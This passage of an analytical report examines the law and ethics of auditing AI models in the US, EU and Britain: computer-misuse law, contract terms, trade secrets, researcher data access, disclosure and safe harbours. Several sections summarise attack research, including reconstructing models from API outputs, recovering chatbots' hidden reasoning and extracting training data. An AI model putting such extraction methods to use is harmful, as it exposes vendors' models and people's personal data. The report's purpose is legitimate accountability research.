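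The CFAA is much less of a concern when the model runs on the auditor's own phone, because the owner of a device can authorise access to it. That changes if the auditor uses what they find in the app to enter parts of the vendor's servers that are closed to users.

### Terms of service

Contract law applies to more audit methods than any other area of law, because nearly every app and API requires its users to accept terms. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users, for example, barred them from reverse engineering its models, extracting output automatically, and using output to develop competing models. A bias audit that sends thousands of automated queries could break the rule on automatic extraction even if the auditor never tried to access the weights.

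Fair use doesn't necessarily excuse a breach of contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a software licence that prohibited reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed it. The Eighth Circuit took a similar position in *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), which concerned an unofficial server for Blizzard's games. But the Fifth Circuit had held in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988) that federal copyright law overrode a Louisiana statute allowing such prohibitions. Whether a ban on decompiling binds an auditor who accepted it therefore depends partly on where the vendor sues.

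An auditor who complies with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) may still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Damages for breach of contract usually depend on the loss the vendor can prove, and a university that tests a few thousand prompts would cause far less loss than hiQ, which was collecting profiles for a business.

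Even without suing, a vendor can close the auditor's account, which may end the study and take away a tool the auditor needs for other work. An exemption from section 1201 or a narrower CFAA would not prevent this, but a voluntary safe harbour could if the vendor promised to keep good-faith researchers' accounts open.

### When a secret is fair to discover

Trade-secret law restricts reverse engineering less than most of the other layers of law do. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty to keep it, and states that reverse engineering is not improper. In *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court had already described reverse engineering as a fair and honest way to discover a secret. Someone who buys a product and works out how it functions has normally not broken trade-secret law.

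A vendor also has to take reasonable measures to protect its secret. A company that ships an unencrypted model to millions of phones probably doesn't meet that requirement. Encryption strengthens the vendor's claim, and a contract term that forbids reverse engineering may too, but courts have not settled whether breaking such a term makes an otherwise lawful discovery improper. An auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement to get the weights has a clear duty of confidentiality, which the reverse-engineering rule doesn't remove.

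*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) casts some doubt on whether an auditor can safely reconstruct something like the weights from a model's outputs, even though the vendor shows those outputs to anyone who asks. Compulife let the public request life-insurance quotes from its database one at a time, and the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million. The Eleventh Circuit held that although each quote was public, taking so many could amount to acquiring the database by improper means. The defendants were competitors, and the court did not set a limit on how many quotes a person may collect, so it is unclear how the ruling would apply to an academic who queries a model a few hundred thousand times to build a copy.

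## What do European and British law allow, and what access do they grant?

An auditor in the EU or Britain who may lawfully use a program also has a right to study it while it runs, and the vendor's terms can't remove that right. US courts, by contrast, have enforced contracts that ban reverse engineering. However, the European right rarely extends to decompiling. EU law also requires the largest platforms to give researchers data, but regulators had approved no applications for internal data by mid-September 2026.

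### Studying and decompiling a program

The Software Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), protects programs by copyright, but not the ideas and principles behind them. Article 5(3) lets anyone with a right to use a copy "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" to work out those ideas and principles, but only while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program in ways they are already entitled to.

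The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this right to a company that had studied SAS's statistics software to write a competing product. It held that a licensee needs no permission to study a program, and that copyright in the program does not cover its functionality or the format of its data files, according to IPPT's *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012).

Decompiling a program normally requires the owner's permission. Article 6 waives this requirement only if decompiling is indispensable for making an independently created program work with other programs, and nobody may use the resulting information for another goal. Publishing findings about an app, which is the purpose of the audit, looks very much like another goal, even though an auditor could argue that a monitoring tool is an independent program that has to work with the app.

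The *Top System* ruling of October 2021 added a second ground for decompiling. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment agency, had decompiled part of an application it licensed from Top System in order to disable a faulty function. The Court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting Article 6's conditions. According to IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022), the purchaser may do only what the correction requires and may not use the result for anything else.

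The right to decompile a program to correct errors is of little use to outside auditors, because they measure errors rather than correct them. A university that licenses exam software has a better claim. If the face detector failed so often on students with darker skin that they could not sit their exams, the university could argue that this was an error and decompile the program to fix it. It could not then use the decompiled code for a general study of bias.

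Article 8 of the Software Directive makes contract terms void if they conflict with the rights to study a program, to decompile it for interoperability or to make a back-up copy. It does not mention the right to correct errors, which comes from Article 5(1). The law firm Wiggin reads *Top System* to mean that a contract can't ban error correction outright but can regulate how the purchaser decompiles the program.

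### Trade secrets and the vendor's terms

The Trade Secrets Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Article 3 allows people to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a "legally valid duty" not to.

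Terms of service can create such a duty. The directive's preamble treats reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", but adds that the law can limit such agreements, as the Software Directive does for the study of a running program. A clause that bans all study of an app therefore probably creates no valid duty to refrain from ordinary observation, but a ban on decompiling the app for an audit may well be valid.

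Copying a model file may also breach Article 4, which prohibits unauthorised copying of electronic files that contain a secret and are "lawfully under the control" of the secret's holder. It is debatable whether a vendor still controls a file it has sent to millions of phones.

Article 5 requires courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim if the defendant was exercising freedom of expression, or was revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest. An audit that uncovers unlawful discrimination fits the second exception better than one that finds a model merely inaccurate, but the auditor usually can't know beforehand which it will find. Neither exception is a defence to a copyright claim.

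### Are weights a computer program?

The Software Directive covers programs "in any form" but does not define a program. The Court of Justice has not decided whether a model's weights count as one, and rulings on related questions support different answers.

The English Court of Appeal held in *Emotional Perception* (2024) that the weights of a neural network are a computer program, because they instruct a machine to process information in a particular way. This was a patent case about a system that recommends music, so it doesn't settle the question for copyright. The Supreme Court changed the patent test in 2026 but also treated a neural network as a program.

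*Sony v Datel* (2024) offers some support for the opposite view. Datel sold software that let players cheat in a PlayStation game by changing values the game stored in memory. The Court of Justice held that the directive protects a program's code and not the variable data the program uses while running. A vendor could answer that weights are different because they stay fixed and determine what the model does.

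The directive also requires a program to be "the author's own intellectual creation", so the doubt about human authorship in US law also arises under the directive. British law is more favourable to vendors on this point because it can protect a computer-generated work with no human author.

The answer affects copying and unlocking in different ways:

| Legal status of the weights | Copying the file | Breaking a lock on it |
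|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Needs permission or an exception | The Software Directive targets trade in tools made solely for this, not the act itself |
| Another kind of copyright work | Needs permission or an exception | The EU's Information Society Directive prohibits the act |
| Not a copyright work | Copyright does not restrict it | Copyright's rules on locks do not apply |

An auditor with an encrypted model would therefore be better off if the law treated the weights as a program rather than as another kind of work. The auditor would also have the right to study the model as it runs, but would not clearly be allowed to move the weights to a laptop and run them there, since the app's licence may not cover that. If copyright does not protect weights at all, trade-secret law becomes the main obstacle, along with copyright in any code packaged with them.

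### Public data from large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and places its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026, bringing the total to 28 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). It classified ChatGPT as a search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply.

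Article 40(12) requires these services to give researchers access to data that is public on their interfaces, for studies of systemic risks in the EU. These risks include harm to minors, discrimination and election interference. Researchers apply directly to the service and do not have to work at a university.

Results have varied widely between platforms. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, and fined it €120 million in a decision that also covered other breaches. In the same decision, the Commission determined that platforms may not use their contracts to ban researchers from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from web pages), according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

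On 17 February 2026, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the court treated access as a right that researchers can enforce themselves, and in their own country instead of Ireland, where X has its European base. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals count as researchers and that the non-profit was an activist group.

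The article is by people who work for the claimant and for the organisation that supported its case. They acknowledge, however, that an earlier case failed because the non-profit had waited too long to sue, and that the new ruling does not strictly bind other German courts.

### Internal data for vetted researchers

Article 40(4) covers data that is not public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for requesting it, which opened in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision and sends the platform a formal request.

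The regulation's examples of what researchers can request include:

- data used to personalise recommendations;
- results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users;
- data on content moderation systems, including logs of changes to them.

A platform can ask the coordinator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Commercial considerations can justify changing the form of access, but they don't automatically justify refusing it. For instance, researchers might have to work in a secure environment from which they can't take the data.

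Progress has been slow. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg in September that none had yet succeeded. Weller also listed conditions that a small team may struggle to meet, such as recognised data-security standards and a separate application for each platform.

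Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. They applied in October 2025 and heard in February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven conditions. Most applications end up with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator asks researchers based in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator first because it expects so many applications.

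Public-data requests have gone better on some platforms. In other conference notes, Bruns reports that TikTok approved about three-quarters of applications and X rejected about three-quarters. The figure for X doesn't necessarily contradict the Commission's 4.7%, since some requests may have been pending and the counts may cover different periods.

### Why access to data is not access to the model

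Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by limiting the term to predefined, aggregated and anonymised datasets. On a broad reading, "data" includes a file of weights. But the regulation's examples are records of what a system did and how it changed. They mention neither weights nor a right to run new inputs through a model. The list is open-ended, so a researcher could request weights, but would have to show that the study needed them.

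Auditors can still learn things from records that they can't learn from access to the model. For example, TikTok's internal records of decisions about accounts might show what it did with its age estimates. Change logs could show when OpenAI switched a ChatGPT conversation to another model, which outsiders comparing the website with the API had to guess.

This scheme has a gap for models that run on users' devices. TikTok, for example, wrote its age estimates to an encrypted file on the user's phone. If the estimates never reached its servers, TikTok could truthfully say it had no such data to hand over, and auditors would have to collect the estimates from users' phones.

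### What regulators can inspect

Regulators have stronger powers than researchers, and some of these extend to the model itself.

| Who | What they can examine | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the DSA | Databases and algorithms, with explanations from the company | To supervise very large platforms and search engines |
| European Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act | A general-purpose model, through an API or other technical means, including source code | If documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks |
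| National market surveillance authorities, under the AI Act | Documentation and training data, and source code as a last resort | To check high-risk systems |
| Notified bodies, under the AI Act | The trained model, including its parameters, after other means have failed | To certify some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones |

The clearest reference to weights is in the last row. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that manufacturers pay to certify products before sale. They have access to the system before it reaches users, when they cannot yet observe how it performs in use.

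The Commission has used its DSA powers on live services. In January 2025 it ordered X to provide access to some of its commercial APIs so that officials could examine content moderation and how posts spread. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok can contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

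Outside researchers can't invoke any of these powers. But both acts let the Commission appoint independent experts, so an academic could examine a model on its behalf. This may be a more realistic way to get weights than Article 40, but the Commission would choose the question and could keep the results confidential. The DSA requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors get access to internal data and premises, but the company selects them.

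An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until those dates, authorities can't use their access to source code to check compliance with the postponed requirements. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 as planned.

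A model that guesses age and sex from faces might be high-risk as biometric categorisation. That depends on whether the act treats age and sex as sensitive or protected attributes, and on whether the function is a minor part of another service, such as a camera filter.

### Britain after Brexit

Britain kept the rules of the Software Directive in its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 50BA gives lawful users a right to observe, study and test a program that a contract can't remove. Section 50B allows decompiling for interoperability. The act's general exception for non-commercial research expressly excludes decompiling, so British auditors can't rely on a flexible defence like American fair use.

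The Court of Justice decided *Top System* after the Brexit transition period ended, so British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it. LexisNexis' *CJEU in Top System v Belgium* (2021) links the ruling to section 50C, which lets lawful users copy or adapt a program when their lawful use requires it, including to correct errors, unless their contract prohibits this.

The main criminal risk comes from the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove any damage. Access is unauthorised if the person neither has the right to control that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does.

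In *Allison* (1999), the House of Lords held that permission to access some data does not cover other data of the same type. An American Express employee was allowed to view the customer accounts assigned to her but had looked up others. The US Supreme Court also asks which parts of a computer a person may enter, but in Britain the consent itself can set the limits. Terms of service could therefore matter more in Britain, at least if the auditor has read them and knows that the vendor has refused consent.

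An auditor studying an app on their own phone has a good argument that they control access to what is on the phone. The argument doesn't extend to the vendor's servers. Someone who opens a new account after a ban would find it hard to claim they thought the vendor consented.

The act has no defence for research in the public interest. Members of the House of Lords tried to add one through a data bill in 2024 and 2025, but the government did not accept it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report security vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. A defence on those terms would leave out most audits of bias, as the American exemption for security research does.

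Britain has no counterpart in operation to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), though the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a scheme for research into online safety. Boutopoulou (2026), the lead author of a report on the subject for a publicly funded taskforce, was still calling for better access in September 2026 in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. British researchers can apply under the DSA because it does not require applicants to be based in the EU, but they have to study risks there.

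### The TikTok and Instagram audit under these rules

West and colleagues worked in Wisconsin, so European law did not govern their audit. If a team in Berlin or London repeated it, the legal position of each step would be roughly as follows.

| Step | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run TikTok and show photographs to its camera | Clearly permitted under copyright law | A lawful user may test a running program, whatever the contract says |
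| Log the app's inputs and outputs through a modified operating system | Arguable, with a strong case | This is observation of a running program, but no leading ruling covers such tools |
| Decompile the apps to trace the data | Restricted | The exceptions cover interoperability and error correction |
| Replace the step that starts Instagram's model | Arguable | *Datel* allows changes to variable data, but this changes what the code does |
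| Publish error rates | Arguable, with a strong case | Copyright does not protect functionality, but the vendor might claim a trade secret |
| Copy the weights, which the researchers did not do | Restricted or arguable | The answer depends on the status of weights and on who controls the file |

The TikTok audit depended only partly on decompiling, the restricted step. The researchers discovered the model by monitoring the running app. They could have recorded its age estimates without decompiling anything, but they would have lost part of the evidence about where the model's input came from.

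Instagram would be harder to audit this way, because the researchers needed to understand the code to feed its model tens of thousands of images. A European team that wanted to avoid decompiling could select photos by hand and log the scores, but would probably manage only hundreds of images. That might be enough to detect the 16-point gap in AUC for eyeglasses between Asian women and White men, but not the smaller differences.

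## What do auditors owe vendors, users and the public?

Whether an audit harms anyone is a separate question from whether it breaks a law or a contract. Copying a model's weights creates more conflict with the vendor than testing a running product does, but testing can affect the product's other users, the people in the test images and the service itself. Auditors also have to decide whom to tell about a flaw and how much to publish. Some companies promise not to punish good-faith research, but most of these promises cover security flaws and either exclude bias or leave it unclear whether bias is covered.

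### Arguments against taking the weights

Models are expensive to develop, and a copy lets someone else profit from the work. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports reconstructing models that OpenAI and Cohere sell for comparing the meaning of texts. It acknowledges the companies' legitimate interest in profiting from these models.

An auditor who measures a model's error rates on a laptop and then deletes the copy takes no customers from the vendor. The vendor loses money only if the copy reaches a competitor, so lost revenue is a stronger argument against publishing weights than against studying them. Vendors can also combat commercial copying without shutting out auditors. For example, the watermarks that *THEMIS* adds to models inside apps could help an owner prove that a rival's model is a copy.

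A published copy of a model can also help people defeat a safety feature. Anyone with the copied NeuralHash model could search for different pictures that produce the same hash, without Apple seeing the attempts. A copy of an age-checking model would let people alter photographs until one passed. Publishing the model's error rates helps them much less.

A model may have memorised personal data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers chose GPT-2 because the model and its training data were already public, but they still had to reveal some sensitive information to explain the attack.

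Reconstruction doesn't avoid this problem. According to *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022), a copy built from a language model's outputs can greatly worsen privacy leakage, even when the attacker can send only a limited number of queries. A model that returns only an age is less likely to reveal a phone number, but an auditor can't be sure what a model has memorised before examining it.

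### Arguments for taking them

People can't complain about an error they don't know about, so someone else has to look for it. TikTok's model, for example, estimated people's ages whenever the camera was open, and welfare recipients in Rotterdam couldn't tell whether a risk score had picked them for investigation. The vendor is badly placed to choose who looks for errors, because a damaging result may cost it money. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society groups that companies can't be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework".

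Some vendors have restricted access after an unfavourable audit. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports that IBM removed facial recognition from its public API in September 2019, after the audit *Gender Shades* named the company. Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after appearing in a follow-up audit. Withdrawing a flawed product from developers is a good result, but business customers may still have been using it. An auditor with a copy of the weights could have kept testing, but only on that version.

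*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma, taken from earlier work by Kohno and colleagues, that is similar to the question of taking model weights. A breach has exposed sensitive data about the users of an AI hiring tool, and researchers could use the data to find out whether the tool is biased. If only consequences matter, they should study the data when the likely public benefit is large enough, but if people have rights that a good outcome can't override, they shouldn't use it.

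The rights in that example belong to the tool's users. Copying weights mostly affects the vendor, unless the model has memorised personal data. The objection from rights is therefore weaker for weights than for leaked records, because a company's claim to secrecy is weaker than a person's claim to privacy. But the argument from consequences works only if the weights add something to the audit. If an auditor could get the same error rates by running the app, access to the weights has no extra benefit to justify the risk of a leak.

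### Does a legal bar settle the question?

West and colleagues consulted lawyers, treated legal and ethical limits together, and write that they were careful not to break either app's terms of service. *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* lists the violation of intellectual property as an ethical issue in its own right. *Can't Hide Behind the API* justifies its copying of commercial models by arguing that nobody could begin to study defences without knowing how cheaply it can be done.

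The law alone can't settle what auditors owe, because it varies by country. Decompiling an app to trace its data may be fair use in California and a breach of copyright in Germany, but it does the vendor the same harm in both places. The US Register of Copyrights recommended against an exemption for research into AI bias, even though she thought the research was valuable.

Legal permission doesn't make research ethical. Raji and colleagues give the example of IBM's Diversity in Faces, a collection of photographs from Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to have them used in a facial recognition dataset.

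Still, a legal prohibition carries some moral weight, because the auditor accepted the vendor's terms and because students or colleagues may share the legal risk. Auditors also have a conflict of interest, since they want a result they can publish. Lent and colleagues compare much research on the security of language models to the work of "gray hat" hackers, who enter other people's systems without permission to improve security, guided only by their own moral judgment.

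An outside reviewer can judge more impartially than the auditor whether the public interest justifies breaking a rule. *EchoCoT* (2026), a method for recovering the reasoning that a chatbot hides from its users, received approval from an institutional ethics review before publication.

### Test accounts, consent and load

West and colleagues named their test accounts after their own initials and stayed away from other users, but some audits can't avoid them. To test a hiring site for discrimination, auditors may have to invent applicants who differ in one characteristic. At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy described such "sock puppet" accounts as a well-documented way to look for bias. But recruiters may waste time on invented applicants, and a real applicant could lose a place on a shortlist. Auditors can limit the harm by withdrawing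 each application as soon as the site has ranked it.

People who knowingly take part in a study have to consent. For their interviews about TikTok and Instagram, West and colleagues obtained consent and ethics-board approval, and paid each participant $30. They didn't tell participants that they had reached the models through reverse engineering, because they thought this could bias the answers. They did say they didn't know what the apps used the scores for. Withholding the method seems defensible, since it probably didn't change what participants risked by showing their faces. Explaining the method afterwards would remove most of the remaining concern.

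Consent is harder to get right when people donate data from their own accounts. The 800 chatbot users in Wang and colleagues' study submitted chatbot answers that could reflect information the chatbot had stored about them, so a reply to a harmless prompt might reveal more than the person meant to share.

Auditors may also come across personal data by accident. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, from public datasets and labelled them in an isolated environment. Longpre and colleagues propose stricter rules, under which researchers would stop testing, report the exposure at once and delete all copies. Under those rules, the Rotterdam reporters would have had to delete the welfare records that the city sent them by mistake, and would have lost much of their audit. A rule designed for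 passwords may be too strict for records that show how a government treats people and contain no names or addresses.

In audits of face models, covering an under-represented group also exposes more of its members. Raji and colleagues built a test set with equal numbers of pictures of darker- and lighter-skinned celebrities. They write that pictures of Black people in the source collection were twice as likely to end up in the set as pictures of White people. Their counts, 29,613 pictures of Black people and 338,896 of White people, suggest they were more than eleven times as likely.

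One set of faces included no young children because of legal restrictions on exposing children online, and the youngest person in it was 14. West and colleagues state that they collected no data on children, but the FairFace collection they used contains many children's faces. Leaving these out would have protected the children pictured but harmed those the app misjudges, because nobody would have learned that the model estimated toddlers to be 13. Reusing an existing collection and publishing only the scores seems a reasonable compromise. Computer-generated faces avoid the question of consent but can carry the generator's biases.

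Heavy testing can also slow a service down for others. At the hearing, Steven Englund, a lawyer for entertainment and news companies, said that rate limits divide a system's capacity among its users, and that people who exceed them may take capacity from others. Shayne Longpre replied that the researchers in question were paying for their accounts and using the systems normally.

Payment covers the cost of an auditor's queries, but the queries can still slow a service for other users, depending on its size. Cantor and colleagues sent 15,000 questions to public websites, about 1,000 a day for each of five chatbots. That is negligible for ChatGPT, which already had more than 100 million weekly users in early 2024, but the same traffic could disrupt a small company's server. Testing an on-device model puts little or no load on the vendor's servers.

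Morgan Reed, the president of the app developers' association ACT, told the hearing that a tester who doesn't contact the company in advance is essentially "a potentially malicious hacker". Security staff do have to respond to traffic that looks like an attack. But a company that knows an audit is coming can change the system for the test, so an audit announced in advance may lose its ecological validity. Auditors can avoid this by telling the vendor after the test but before publication.

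### When to tell the vendor

In coordinated disclosure, security researchers report a flaw privately and give the vendor an agreed time to fix it, usually 90 days, before they publish. The delay matters because attackers act quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. Yet Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that coordinated disclosure was not common.

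Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors about unprotected or poorly protected models in their apps, and five replied. One didn't know that its models could leak, and another didn't understand what a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect the models. The fifth, whose encryption had failed, began working on stronger protection.

Auditors may also need to report a weakness more than once. In May 2026 a researcher told several AI companies about a weakness in how their APIs handled hidden reasoning, and the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. Researchers later sent them full technical details of attacks that used it (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). All the companies acknowledged this second report, and the attacks stopped working. The technical details or the prospect of publication may have persuaded them.

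The case for a long delay before publication is weaker when the flaw is bias. Few attackers can exploit the news that a model misjudges toddlers' ages, but parents and regulators can use it. A vendor with advance notice might also fix only what the auditor measured. In tests by Raji and colleagues, accuracy at classifying gender differed by at most half a percentage point between the best- and worst-served groups for Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had publicly criticised on that task. The gap was 19 points for Clarifai, which had not been through such an audit.

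However, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points on age. This fits the suspicion that companies fix only the problems that auditors publicise, although three companies are too few to prove it. When an audit finds bias, a few weeks' notice should be enough for the vendor to point out factual errors, and the auditor doesn't have to include the test images.

### What to publish and what to hold back

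Publishing everything lets others check a result, but it can also spread a vendor's model or a working attack. West and colleagues, who had no copied model to withhold, published their code and datasets.

*Can't Hide Behind the API* gave OpenAI and Cohere more than a month's notice before publication and withheld both the copied models and the training code. Its team offers access to researchers who ask. Withholding them limits misuse, but it also lets the team decide who may check its work, the same power that auditors object to when vendors have it.

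*EchoCoT* informed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and promised to release everything for the openly available models it tested, but not the prompts it had optimised for commercial ones. Other researchers will be able to confirm that the method works, but not how well it worked on a particular company's chatbot. If the vendor fixes the flaw, even a full release won't let anyone repeat the test on the live service.

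An auditor who can't share a copied model can still publish the app's version number, the list of test images and the score for each image. Readers could then recalculate the error rates and check the statistics. They would still have to trust that the scores came from the right model, unless a second team repeated part of the test in the app.

### What safe harbours protect

An auditor who fulfils all these duties may still lose an account or receive a legal threat. Longpre and colleagues know of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, is one of their co-authors. They base their wider account of researchers' fears on informal discussions among colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who were too worried to do the research.

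"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that hinder their research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Both would cover research into any flaw, including bias. Neither would protect against criminal charges, which a company can't waive.

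In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard promise that companies can adopt for research on their AI systems. Adopters agree not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne says the promise is in line with several published recommendations, including those in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI.

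The table compares these promises with some companies' policies. The entries for early 2024 come from Longpre and colleagues' review of seven AI companies.

| Promise | Lawsuits | Accounts | Bias research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Company won't sue | Reasonable efforts not to penalise them, and appeals | Included |
| AI framework from HackerOne | Company won't sue | Limited exemption from terms of service | Probably included |
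| OpenAI, early 2024 | Safe harbour | Appeals process | Possibly included, as "academic model safety research" |
| Anthropic and Meta, early 2024 | Safe harbour, but the company alone judges good faith | No appeals process found | Not included |
| Bug bounty at GitHub | Company won't sue | Limited exemption from site rules | Not included |

HackerOne's guide for companies, *Safe Harbor*, covers "unintended outputs" but doesn't mention bias. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, includes discrimination in her description of AI research. A company that adopts the safe harbor would therefore find it hard to argue that a bias audit falls outside it.

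Policies written for security research can be a poor fit for bias audits, even when a company supports such audits. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy expected researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One successful break-in may prove a security flaw, but an auditor needs hundreds or thousands of queries to establish a difference in error rates. The policy also barred researchers from revealing a flaw to third parties or the public without notice from Anthropic, although the company said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

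IBM (2025) limits its safe harbour to research on security flaws that avoids harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". The US Justice Department's definition of good-faith research is almost the same, except that it mentions only harm to individuals and the public. IBM probably means damage to its systems, but the wording could also cover damage to its reputation.

These promises are vaguest about reverse engineering. Longpre and colleagues' model wording would waive claims under section 1201, and that waiver might protect an auditor who bypasses a digital lock in an app. But the wording describes the research as investigation into a system's behaviour, and copying the weights to examine them on a laptop goes beyond that. HackerOne's guide doesn't mention reverse engineering.

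Its promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If an app contains a face model licensed from another firm, that firm could still sue the researcher. The app's vendor would have promised to support the researcher but not to stop the lawsuit.

### Who chooses the auditors?

Critics object that a company that grants permission voluntarily can give it to researchers it likes. According to a talk on the 2024 proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, researchers get explicit permission only through the companies' own selective programmes, and some may fear for their chances of a job at those companies. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get into its programmes, and some applicants never hear back.

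OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers. According to CyberScoop, the company selects the members, commissions the work and can choose which of them do it, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers can find real flaws, but a researcher whose question is unwelcome to OpenAI has no right to join the network.

Longpre and colleagues would let universities, non-profits or a public research programme approve researchers instead. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still work with only a few partners and exclude its critics. Their plan has another weakness for audits of deployed products, because the company could trace queries to each partner's API keys and answer the auditors' queries with a better-behaved model.

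HackerOne's guide deals with part of the criticism by saying that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection, so wide adoption would be an improvement. But HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the framework, and it mentioned Anthropic only as a customer.

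An organisation that adopts the framework still controls which systems researchers may test, because joining doesn't change the scope of its existing programme. A social media company, for example, could allow research on its chatbot but not on the model that estimates users' ages.
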